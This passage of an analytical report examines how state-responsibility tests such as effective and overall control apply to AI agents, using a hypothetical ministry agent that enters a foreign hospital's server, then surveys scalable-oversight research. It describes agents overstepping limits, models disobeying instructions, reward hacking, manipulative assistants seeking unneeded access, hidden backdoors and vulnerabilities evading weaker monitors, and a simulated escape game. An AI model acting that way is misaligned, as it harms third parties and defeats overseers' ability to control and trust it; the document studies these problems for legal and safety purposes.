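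The Court's main objection to overall control was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. It said the test stretched the connection between the state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Cassese complained that this begs the question, and to some extent it does, because the dispute was about which acts count as the state's own. Still, the objection has merit, because under overall control a government that helped to plan a campaign would be responsible for every atrocity its allies committed during it, including those it knew nothing about and would have forbidden.

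The International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment also corrected the ICTY's account of the Nicaragua case. The ICTY had concluded that the Court applied a single test to everyone who was not an official, and that this test required specific instructions to commit the unlawful acts. But the Court treats complete dependence as a separate basis for attribution, and otherwise accepts either instructions or effective control. The test the ICTY rejected was therefore somewhat stricter than the one the Court says it applies. The disagreement over whether control must extend to the particular operation remains.

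### Srebrenica under both tests

Bosnia tried several ways of attributing the massacres to Serbia. It argued that General Ratko Mladić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb army, was a Yugoslav officer because Belgrade had handled his promotion in 1994. The Court was not persuaded, because the Bosnian Serb president appointed the army's officers and they answered to the Bosnian Serb leadership. Bosnia also relied on the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit that filmed the murder of six Muslim prisoners. Intercepted messages described the Scorpions as a unit of Serbia's interior ministry, but the senders appeared to be Bosnian Serb police officials. A British general also testified that such units would have been under Mladić's command.

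The claim based on instructions or effective control failed too, because the decision to kill appeared to have come from the Bosnian Serb army's own main staff. That finding would not have helped Serbia under the overall control test. The main staff headed the army's hierarchy, so if Serbia had overall control of the army, the staff's decision would have been attributable to Serbia, along with everything else the army did. The case would have depended on whether Serbia was still helping to plan or coordinate the army's general activity in July 1995. The tribunal's findings in the Tadić case could not settle this because they were about 1992.

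The evidence that Serbia had overall control of the Bosnian Serbs in 1995 was mixed. Serbia was still giving them very important support, and two Western intelligence services had concluded that the July operations were coordinated with Belgrade. On 14 July, during the killings, Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, told the European Union's negotiator that he had no control over the matter. Mladić arrived at the meeting a few hours later, and with Milošević's intervention the participants seemed to reach an agreement in principle. However, the two leaderships had disagreed over strategy, and there was no hard evidence that the Yugoslav army had helped before the attack. Such disagreements defeated the claim that the Bosnian Serbs were completely dependent on Serbia, but they need not rule out overall control, which allows a group to choose its own tactics. On balance, a court applying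 the tribunal's test would probably have attributed the massacres to Serbia, though the International Court of Justice never had to decide this.

The choice of test mattered a great deal. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Court had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention and could not rule on other violations of the laws of war. Without attributing the genocide to Serbia, the Court could hold it responsible mainly for failing to prevent and punish the genocide. But overall control would have raised an awkward question about intent, because the Court might have held that Serbia committed genocide based on an intent that only the Bosnian Serb commanders were shown to have had.

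### A shared purpose

The dissent of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh offers a way round that difficulty. He argued for overall control only when the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes, for which he considered effective control unsuitable. A state that shares the criminal aim can hardly object that it is being blamed for someone else's plan. The tribunal's remark about orders also makes most sense in such cases, since people who already agree on a crime have little need to instruct each other.

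A claimant would have to prove a common criminal purpose, which may be as hard as finding an order. Al-Khasawneh was readier than the majority to infer purpose from conduct, and would have inferred genocidal intent from the consistent pattern of events across Bosnia. He also regarded a statement the Serbian government made in 2005, after the Scorpions' film was shown on television, as an admission of responsibility. The majority called the statement political and gave it no legal effect. Their disagreement was therefore partly about evidence, and changing the test alone would not have resolved it.

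### The case for changing the test

The best argument against the Court is Cassese's point that the Nicaragua judgment cited no state practice or earlier decisions for effective control. The International Law Commission then adopted the standard in Article 8, relying largely on that judgment, and in 2007 the Court cited Article 8 as customary law. Customary law is supposed to come from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and the Court and the Commission have not shown that by citing each other. Nobody seems to have answered this argument fully, but it doesn't establish overall control, which needs support from state practice just as much.

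Cassese looked for that support in the work of UN bodies. His clearest example is the Al-Khiam prison in southern Lebanon, run by a local militia. In 2000 a UN working group decided that the militia was acting on Israel's behalf, after considering Israeli money, training, joint intelligence work and military coordination. His East Timor example is less convincing. The UN Secretary-General reported evidence of Indonesia's responsibility for the militia violence there even under the International Court of Justice's strict standards, so he did not need a looser test.

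More recent arguments rely mainly on policy. In *In Search of Lost Crime* (2025), Rowe proposes that the International Court of Justice adopt overall control for armed conflict. States increasingly work through groups such as Russia's Wagner Group or Iran-sponsored Hezbollah, and the number of non-international armed conflicts more than doubled between 2001 and 2016. Rowe argues that trials of individual fighters understate the part states play, and that overall control would deal better with the problem of evidence. These are good reasons for governments to want a different rule, but the Court would still have to explain why it has the authority to adopt one. Rowe answers that it has often developed the law of state responsibility before.

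### Where the law stands in 2026

Courts now largely use the two tests for different questions. A government that wants the International Court of Justice to hold another state responsible for an armed group will probably have to prove complete dependence, or else instructions, direction or effective control. In 2025, Rowe still described effective control as the Court's current approach. Criminal courts use overall control to decide whether a war is international, as the International Criminal Court did in 2012 in its first trial judgment, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Because that court tries only individuals, its practice does not contradict the Bosnian Genocide judgment.

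The European Court of Human Rights still applies a test of control over territory. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for abuses in the separatist-held parts of eastern Ukraine, after finding that Russia controlled the area. A human rights claim may therefore succeed on evidence that would not be enough under Article 8.

The choice between the two tests may matter less than expected for the ministry whose agent entered a foreign hospital's server. Rowe's proposal is limited to armed conflict, and the intrusion happened in peacetime. Even the ICTY reserved overall control for organised groups. It required specific instructions or later approval for a single person, which a single agent seems to resemble more closely. The hospital's government would do better to rely on the tribunal's example of the private detective. Like the detective, the ministry's agent received a lawful protective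 task from the state and committed a wrong while carrying it out.

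## Can tests made for armed groups apply to software?

Judges developed the effective control and overall control tests for armed groups, which consist of people. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility, a state's own conduct "must involve some action or omission by a human being". An AI agent is not a human being, and nobody at the ministry decided to enter the hospital's server. On a strict reading, a court might not be able to attribute the intrusion to the state at all. Pacholska notes that a few scholars go roughly that far, arguing that a state is not responsible for what a fully autonomous machine does unless the state had direct and effective control over the machine's actions.

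As *Treaty-Following AI* points out, the commentary requires an act of the state only to "involve" human conduct, not to consist entirely of it, and somebody nearly always deploys, configures or prompts an agent. That satisfies the wording, but it doesn't settle which human act counts. An official may have switched the agent on in January, and the agent may have entered the hospital's server in June. To connect the two, some lawyers treat the agent as a tool, some as an outsider under the state's control, and some as part of the state. The choice determines whether the control tests apply to the agent at all.

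### The agent as a tool

The simplest answer is that an agent is a tool and that whoever uses it performs the act. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, defends this view for weapons that select targets in ways their users cannot fully predict. A soldier who fires such a weapon launches an attack even if the weapon malfunctions and hits civilians, although the soldier may not be guilty of a crime in that case. Soldiers are organs of their state under Article 4, so the attack is also the state's act, and no court needs to ask whether the state controlled the weapon.

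Gaeta relies on Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the International Law Commission's rules of attribution. Ago reasoned that a state has no body and cannot physically act, and that an official's act becomes the state's only because a legal rule makes it so. Gaeta adds that the rules are based on function, so an official's conduct counts as the state's when the official is doing the state's work. The ministry's work includes defending its network. If its officials used an agent for that purpose, the intrusion is an act of the state under the tool view, even if it surprised them.

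This fits a missile better than it fits the ministry's agent. A soldier who fires a missile has at least attacked something, while the officials who started the agent did not direct it at the hospital or at anyone else. The intrusion is their act only if using the agent includes everything it does in pursuit of its task, which is a broad idea of use. A narrower idea seems worse, though, because a state would then be responsible for less as its software became less predictable. Gaeta warns that states could blame unlawful attacks on software that nobody can explain, when outsiders already learn very little about how states conduct military operations.

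Unpredictability might still matter as an excuse. Under force majeure, a state is not responsible for a breach if an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical malfunction in a weapon usually qualifies. Gaeta doubts that an AI weapon's mistaken attack would easily meet the strict conditions. The ministry would have an especially weak case, since it chose an agent so that the agent could find its own methods.

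Haataja takes the same view of software in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's collection *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). One of his examples is Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The programs attacked one another's software and repaired their own, and nobody could intervene once the contest had started. Mayhem's choices about which flaws to repair often surprised its developers. Haataja thinks this makes no legal difference, because the developers had set the goal and Mayhem was still working towards it.

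Under the tool view, the control tests still apply, but to the people who use the agent. If a private contractor runs the ministry's agent, the contractor performs the act, and a court has to decide whether the state instructed, directed or controlled the contractor. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, makes the same distinction for armed conflict. Article 4 covers AI that a state's own forces use, and the control tests matter when an armed group uses it. She favours overall control for such groups because opaque software makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. This reason is only partly convincing, because evidence about who planned the operation would still come from people and their records, even if nobody can explain why the software selected a certain house.

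### Boutin's four scenarios

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, sets a stricter requirement for human conduct. She argues that a person's conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach, and that this conduct ties the breach to the state. She then examines four kinds of system to identify the people whose conduct matters in each.

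| Kind of system | Example | Whose conduct ties the breach to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Under a person's direct control | Object recognition that helps a soldier who can also see the target | The soldier's |
| Autonomous once someone has activated it | Air defence in automatic mode | That of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits |
| Advises a person who decides | Software that suggests targets | That of the person who approves the target, or of those who adopted the system |
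| Independent and beyond human control | None yet; a future and perhaps sentient AI | Possibly nobody's, so the AI itself might count as acting for the state |

In air defence, the person at the console may be able to abort an attack, but has so little time and information that Boutin regards the override as meaningless. She therefore relies on the military or political decision to deploy the system. Software that suggests targets is harder to classify. Formally, the person who approves a target makes the decision, but the software may have drawn on more data than anyone could check in the time available. If that makes the approval superficial, she again looks to the people who adopted the system.

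The independent AI is speculative, and Boutin doesn't say that anyone should build it. She thinks that if it existed, its link to any human conduct could be too weak for attribution. A court could then treat the AI as an outsider that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, which would bring it under Article 8. She has doubts about this suggestion because it implies that software is an independent being, which supports the idea that AI could have legal personality or moral agency, and she would rather preserve the role of humans.

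Gaeta objects that the causal link is no weaker for the independent AI than for the systems where Boutin accepts it. With automatic air defence, the state is responsible because someone decided to deploy the system. If that decision is enough of a cause, the decision to deploy the independent AI should be too. Gaeta also argues that a causal requirement this broad would not exclude any system that officials deploy. A court might as well drop the requirement and ask only whether the people who deployed the system were acting for the state.

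Boutin has a partial reply. Gaeta describes the disputed system as a weapon whose operator cannot intervene, but Boutin means an AI that could evolve and behave beyond human control. The commanders of an air defence battery set the limits within which it can fire. If a system outgrows the limits its commanders set, one of the links Boutin relied on is lost. Gaeta's argument is still stronger, because deploying a system that might outgrow its limits is also a human choice. Boutin herself writes that wrongful conduct involving AI can "always be traced back to human choices".

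Article 8 is also an awkward solution to the problem Boutin sets. She suggests that Article 7 might cover an AI that goes beyond its instructions, but Gaeta points out that this rule does not extend to outsiders who come under Article 8. A claimant would have to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled the operation, yet Boutin proposed this route for AI that had escaped human control. A lenient court might accept a general instruction given at the start of the mission. But giving that instruction is human conduct, so there would be no need to treat the AI as an outsider.

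### The agent as part of the state

Pacholska proposes that states should answer for fully autonomous weapons much as they answer for their organs. The Articles do not mention state agents, but the commentary often refers to "organs or agents", and the International Court of Justice once defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". The judges had humans in mind, but Pacholska sees nothing in the definition that would prevent extending it to objects, and she would read Article 4 as covering such state agents. She explicitly presents this as a proposal for future law; for present systems, she thinks the commander's decision to authorise the weapon is enough. There is currently no general rule on a state's responsibility for its objects, only special regimes such as the one for objects in space.

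Haataja thinks the existing text has room for software. Articles 4 and 5 and the commentary on Article 8 refer to an "entity" as well as a person. An entity need not have any separate status in national law, so he sees no conceptual difficulty in treating a software agent as an organ. Boutin, however, takes "entity" to mean collective bodies of human beings. The commentary gives her some support. In a passage Haataja quotes, "person or entity" includes any natural or legal person, from a single office holder to a department or commission. Software is not on that list unless a state has made it a legal person.

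Haataja's argument therefore works best in the situation he imagines, where a state gives its software legal personality hoping to disown what the software does. He argues that this would fail because attribution depends on the entity's real relationship with the state, not its label. That seems right, and Article 4 already treats disguised organs the same way. *Treaty-Following AI* also concludes that personality is unnecessary, and warns that international personality could blur the state's responsibility by separating the agent from the state that deployed it.

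Haataja argues that software cannot act contrary to its programming and so cannot act outside its instructions. This was reasonable for Stuxnet, whose developers wrote its behaviour into its code, but it holds less well for a present-day agent, because the operator's instructions are only one influence on what a trained model does. *Treaty-Following AI* reports findings that models violated clear prohibitions in their instructions when these conflicted with what they treated as their main goals. If the ministry said that its agent had disobeyed, that might therefore be true.

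That would be no defence if the agent counted as an organ and was acting in that capacity, which is the main advantage of the organ view. The tool view leads to the same result when officials run the agent themselves, but a claimant has to show that they used it, whereas under the organ view it may be enough to show that the agent was the state's. This could help claimants in cases involving covert operations, since investigators may be able to trace software to a government without learning who operated it.

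States have not clearly chosen between these views. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2022 that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that might involve such weapons. *Treaty-Following AI* reads this as a sign that states may accept AI systems as state agents. The statement doesn't go that far, because it assumes the act is the state's and leaves open how a court would decide whether it is. The article also makes a more practical suggestion, that states signing a treaty about AI agents could write into it that each of them answers for the agents it deploys.

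### Does an agent depend completely on its operator?

*Treaty-Following AI* also argues that an agent could be a de facto state organ under the International Court of Justice's test of complete dependence. An agent runs only while someone supplies computing power. The article assumes that the state supplies it, and argues that this continuous support, together with the state's power to set the agent's goals, would probably make the agent completely dependent on the state, even if a company had trained the underlying model. Everything the agent did as the state's instrument would then be the state's act, including the intrusion into the hospital.

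The comparison with the contras at first favours attribution, because an agent stops when its servers do, whereas the contras kept fighting after American military aid had stopped. But the state must also have used the control that this dependence gave it. The international lawyer James Crawford, whom Haataja cites, draws three other considerations from the Nicaragua case: whether the state created the group, whether its involvement went beyond training and money, and whether it chose or paid the group's political leaders.

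Supplying computing power clearly goes beyond providing training and money, but it does little to show whether the state exercised complete control. An agent also has no political leaders, unless the choice of model and its standing instructions count as something similar. A ministry that supplies the servers and writes one sentence of instructions has not obviously controlled the agent in all fields.

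The Court also asked whether a group had any real independence. The Bosnian Serbs had enough, because their leaders disagreed with Belgrade about strategy. An agent that picks its own route into a hospital has some freedom over methods, and one that ignores a prohibition arguably has more, but neither looks much like the political independence of leaders with their own war aims. The Court wanted to stop states from avoiding responsibility by acting through groups whose independence was a fiction, and a ministry that disowned software running on its own servers would be doing something very similar. If the ministry also directed the agent's work closely, a court could reasonably find complete dependence. It would rarely need to, because the ministry's officials are already state organs, and under the tool view the agent's acts would also be the state's.

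The argument is much weaker where a state works through others, which is where it would be more useful. Suppose one company built the agent, a second hosts it in its data centre, and a state gives it instructions. The agent needs the host's machines at every moment. It may also need the developer, which might be able to change the model or withdraw access to it. The state contributes a task and a monthly payment. If dependence on computing power were decisive, the agent would be an instrument of the hosting company, which may not know what the agent is doing. The United States paid for much of what the contras used, and the Court did not treat that as enough, so it may not help to argue that the state in effect supplies the machines by paying for them.

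The state's instructions to the agent are better evidence than its payments for hosting. If an official told the agent to enter the hospital's server, a claimant could rely on that instruction without proving dependence. If the official gave only a general task, the claimant would still have to show how much control the state exercised.

The difficulty is plainer with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Suppose a government encourages sympathetic hackers abroad to run such a model on their own computers and sends them a list of targets. The government supplies no computing power, and the copies would keep working if it withdrew, so they do not depend on the state in the way the article describes. A court would have to examine the government's relationship with the hackers, as it would if they had used ordinary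 tools. The target list would be important evidence because it might amount to instructions to attack those targets.

A state could escape the dependence argument by moving its agent onto other people's machines, as Stuxnet shows. According to Haataja, Stuxnet's creators could control it through their own servers, but the computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were not connected to a network, so everything Stuxnet needed was in its code. Once inside, it ran on Iranian computers, so under a test based only on computing power, it would have depended on Iran. *Treaty-Following AI* also argues from kill switches, but that argument concerns the power to stop an agent, which a state may lack when the agent is running somewhere else.

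### Is a fleet of agents an organised group?

Overall control raises a different problem, because the Yugoslavia tribunal reserved it for organised, hierarchical groups, and a single agent has no chain of command. However, an operator may run thousands of copies of one model, and these could resemble an organised group in the way that mattered to the tribunal, which was central influence over many members. An operator that changes a model or its standing instructions can affect every copy that uses them, and a mistake in either can spread in the same way. Gaeta cites a warning by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in all identical ones.

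Copies of a model may be easier to influence from the centre than members of a militia, whose commanders have their own aims. This makes overall control more plausible for a fleet than for the ministry's single agent, although no court seems to have considered the point. The operator would still need to help plan or coordinate what the fleet does. A state that only rents a thousand copies and lets a contractor direct them has done little more than equip the contractor.

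### When the operator is a company

When a company runs an agent on a state's behalf, the control tests apply as usual to the relationship between the state and the company. Haataja refers to Hannah Tonkin's work on private military companies, which looks closely at the contract. A state is more likely to have effective control if it set the goals of the particular operation and had a decisive role in planning it. If the contract is broad, such as "keep our network safe", and leaves the company to plan its own work, a claimant needs other evidence that the state controlled what happened in the field.

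The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, contains an example close to the hospital case. In Haataja's summary, a company carrying out a cyber operation under a state's effective control can no longer use the planned server, so it switches to one in a third country and violates that country's rights. The violation is attributable to the state because it was incidental to the operation. If the company also copies data about a business competitor from the server, the copying is not attributable. By the same reasoning, if the ministry closely controlled a contractor's effort to trace an attack, the agent's entry into the hospital would probably be the state's act. If the contractor had also set the agent to collect patient data for its own business, the state would not be responsible for the collection on this basis.

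*Treaty-Following AI* notes that private businesses, including those that run agents for their own purposes, have no international liability for the harm they cause. A state can still breach its own duties in relation to these businesses. Boutin argues that states must take reasonable steps, including regulation where necessary, to prevent private AI developers from causing human rights violations. *Treaty-Following AI* also suggests that a treaty could hold each party responsible when any AI agent operating from its territory violates the treaty's terms. A claimant would then have to prove where the agent was operating from, but not that the state controlled it.

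Without such a treaty, the control tests apply to companies only by analogy. The analogy helps answer the objection that an AI agent is not human, because a company also acts only through people. Gaeta observes that, under theories of corporate crime, a company is at fault either because the acts and intentions of individuals are imputed to it or because of how it is organised, and that people are responsible for the organisation too. The case for treating an agent as a tool is therefore about as strong for a company's security team as for a ministry. The tests also point to useful facts, such as who chose the hospital's server and whether anyone was guiding the agent at the time.

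The organ view applies less well to software. Its advantage for a claimant comes from Article 7, which depends on an official capacity that a private company ordinarily does not have. A court would have to find a substitute in national law, perhaps by asking whether the agent was doing the company's business. A claimant also could not win damages just by showing that a company had something like effective control of its agent. Who pays depends on national law, which may hold a company liable for harm it had no practical way to control.

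## How well can an overseer follow a more capable agent?

The ministry had effective control of the entry into the hospital's server only if some official directed or controlled that operation. An official who cannot tell what the agent is doing can hardly do either. Effective control therefore requires someone on the operator's side to understand the operation well enough to steer it. Overall control may not require this. A sponsor can equip a militia and help plan its campaign without following any single raid, and a ministry could choose an agent's tools and missions without being able to understand its logs.

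The precondition doesn't require full technical understanding, though. The Americans who helped direct the raid on Corinto had to know which port the boats were heading for, but not how to repair an outboard motor. Similarly, an analyst must recognise that the agent is about to enter a third party's machine, but need not follow every line of code it uses to get in. The precondition doesn't apply to instructions. An official who orders the agent into the hospital has given an instruction under Article 8, however poorly he understands the method.

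### Training signals and live actions

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that much of the research on scalable oversight uses oversight to produce training signals. An overseer judges a model's outputs and developers use the judgments to adjust the model, so the overseer is not watching an agent at work. At deployment, by contrast, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept what one model has produced.

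Only oversight of live actions could count as control of an operation. Someone who graded a model's practice answers in the spring may have shaped the agent's general tendencies, but did not control what it did at the hospital in June. Experiments on training are still relevant because they measure how well an overseer can tell good work from bad when it comes from a more capable system, a skill that live oversight also requires.

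### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models take opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments for a few rounds. The judge, a person or a weaker model, sees the exchange and decides which side is right. In training, the winner earns the reward. The judge only has to notice whose claims survive, not solve the problem. Debate works if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

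People seem to benefit from debate, though not by much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants, who judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of single judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%. Groups that weighted each member's vote by confidence did best, at 65.3%. Debate helped weaker models less when they were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models showed no clear gain, and the small Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

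A skilled debater can also exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average debate may be less vulnerable. But training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

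In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second model criticise it before a weaker judge. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first objection. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests a form of live oversight that takes few resources, in which a second model objects to a proposed step and the analyst checks the objection.

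*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) found that a critic kept a weaker judge reliable for longer during training. A model trained on mathematics without a critic learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers. With a critic, the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and it held that level as training continued. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's responses because in early trials it won almost every time by writing more.

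### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018 for tasks whose results a person cannot evaluate without help. Developers first train helper models on simpler tasks that a person can judge. The helpers then assist the person in evaluating a harder task. Developers use the person's verdicts to train a reward model, and use that model to train a stronger system, which can serve as a helper in the next round. At the ministry, one helper might list the servers an agent had contacted and another might look up their owners. The overseer would then judge the agent's work from these reports and the result.

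The evidence on its components is mixed. Model-written critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, but according to Elasky and colleagues, the models sometimes report problems that don't exist. They also cite earlier work showing that larger models write better critiques but produce output that is harder to criticise. Splitting up the evaluation also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

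### Supervision of intermediate steps

Under this method, the overseer judges whether each step of a worked solution is sound, and developers train the model on those judgments. Lightman and colleagues showed that in mathematics this could work better than marking only the final answer.

Checking an agent's steps is useful because its result may not show how it got there. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes that two runs can earn the same outcome reward even though only one met the task's conditions along the way. An agent that traced an attacker by breaking into a hospital and one that asked the hospital for its records might both return the right name.

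Finding something that can grade the steps is difficult. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) relies on automatic checkers of intermediate actions, which many open-ended tasks don't have. *VeriGate* (2026) tests its method on mathematical reasoning and leaves tool use and long-range planning to future work. A step in a proof can be judged on its face, but whether "connect to this address" is acceptable depends on who owns the machine and what they have allowed.

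### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023. A weak model labels a set of examples, developers train a strong model on those labels, and researchers then test whether the strong model outperforms the weak one. The weak model, acting as overseer, sees only the training examples and decides only their labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that, in the original experiments, a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

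*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of this result, in which the weak teacher's labels draw out what the strong model had already learned in its earlier training. But the strong model still performs worse than models trained on correct labels, according to *Trust Functions* (2026), and the gain can eventually collapse if the weak teacher supplies too many labels.

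This method is the furthest from control of an operation, because the overseer never sees the strong model act. Its success does not show that the overseer could follow the model, because the method succeeds when the model is right where the overseer would have been wrong, and those are the cases the overseer is least able to judge.

### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often oversight succeeds as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one model acted as the overseer and another tried to defeat it. From the results they calculated two Elo scores for each model, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then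 compared both scores with the model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, to see how quickly each skill grows with general capability.

They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. This is the idea behind recursive reward modelling. A chain fails if any link fails. The table gives their estimates for the most favourable number of links when the final system is 400 general Elo points ahead of the first overseer.

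| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading two models' arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping the company that built it | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin. A random player would almost never win the other games, so the low success rates there do reflect some skill. Success generally falls further as the capability gap between overseer and agent widens.

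The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half their games against the weakest inspectors, so the estimate of 10.0% seems to depend on extending the trend lines well beyond the games the models had played. More capable attackers were more likely to write malfunctions that worked, but they did not hide them any better.

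Wargames is the closest to the ministry's situation because the overseer has to respond while the other side is still acting. But both sides only described their actions, and a third model narrated what happened over five turns and decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from actually escaping.

### Questioning a single model

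An analyst at the ministry would usually be able to question one agent, for example about why it wanted to connect to a certain server, rather than listen to two opposing models. Carro and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which people questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer. The questioning did not help, as people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that passing a check is evidence for a claim only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing. In their example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no clashes. The organiser picks one requirement at random, such as that a speaker, Lee, can attend both of her sessions, and checks it against fixed records. If the two sessions overlap, the check fails whatever the model says about them. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour does not meet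 this condition, but a log that the agent cannot alter might.

In their experiments, which drew largely on runs from *Trust but Verify* (2026), a weaker verifier model challenged a stronger model's answers. The researchers compared the answers the verifier accepted without any change with the rest. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted were right 93.5% of the time, and the rest 51.1%. A pair of GPT models gave a similar result, while a Gemini pair showed no clear difference. The Haiku verifier also accepted only 6% to 9% of the wrong answers that the other model was deliberately defending.

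On 513 harder questions, however, the same Claude verifier accepted 32.1% of the false answers and only 25.0% of the true ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was true. A more capable pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, still did reasonably well, accepting 73.5% of true answers and 36.9% of false ones. An overseer who judges an agent's routine work well can therefore be useless at judging its hardest work, and may be unable to tell from experience where the change occurs.

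### Advice from a third party

A second model can advise the person while the agent is talking. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions with the help of an AI system that sometimes had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate. The manipulative system succeeded 65.4% of the time. When a weaker model read the conversation and sent the person private warnings, the manipulative system's success rate fell to 30.4%. The adviser could not see the other model's private reasoning or block anything.

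In one scenario close to an agent's normal work, a coding assistant asked for access to the user's whole home directory, which it did not need. The adviser's warnings reduced its success by 39 percentage points, but they also reduced the success of honest assistants by 8.6 points. Some users who received warnings refused the folder access that an honest assistant needed, though they typically offered it specific files instead.

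In simulations with models in place of the users, the adviser's capability made little difference. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without an adviser, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. This is more encouraging than the results of Engels and colleagues, possibly because a manipulator has to work through sentences the user can read, whereas a malfunction in a program can stay hidden from anyone who doesn't understand the code. A weak adviser may therefore be a real help to an official deciding whether to grant an agent's request, but the ministry's agent didn't ask anyone before it entered the hospital's server.

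### Two hundred acts

Suppose an overseer judges each of an agent's acts correctly 95% of the time, which is better than most of the judges above. Over 200 independent acts, the overseer will misjudge about ten. The chance of judging all 200 correctly is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. The chance of a perfect record falls below one half after 14 acts. To have an even chance of judging all 200 correctly, the overseer would need an accuracy of about 99.65%. Engels and colleagues use the same arithmetic for repeated oversight in which a single failure would be permanent.

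If only one of the 200 acts is harmful, nearly all of these ten mistakes will be false alarms. The overseer still has a 95% chance of recognising the harmful act, but only about one alarm in eleven will be real. Checking a random sample of the log is a poor substitute for reviewing all of it, because an analyst who wants a 95% chance of finding the one harmful entry has to inspect 190 of the 200.

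Effective control concerns one operation at a time. If the analyst understood the entry into the hospital and let it go ahead, his mistakes about other acts do not affect whether the ministry controlled that one. The error rate is a stronger objection to the general claim that an operator controls everything its agent does because someone reviews every act. With 95% accuracy, that claim is almost certainly false for a run of this length.

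### Keeping the rate of bad acts down

Since some errors are unavoidable, an operator might try to limit how often they occur. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this for live actions. An agent proposes several actions, and a panel of weaker models scores each against a cautious default. The system then picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the panel's concern, where λ sets how cautious the system is. λ rises after each harmful action and falls slightly after each harmless one. With a target of 5% harmful actions, a harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it, so λ stays level when about one action in twenty is harmful.

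They tested the method on 300 software repairs. In about half the cases, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in its most thorough repair. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each repair, each seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The share of chosen repairs that contained a planted vulnerability was 55.0% without oversight and 5.0% with a 5% target. But the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, barely above the 12.0% from always choosing the most cautious repair.

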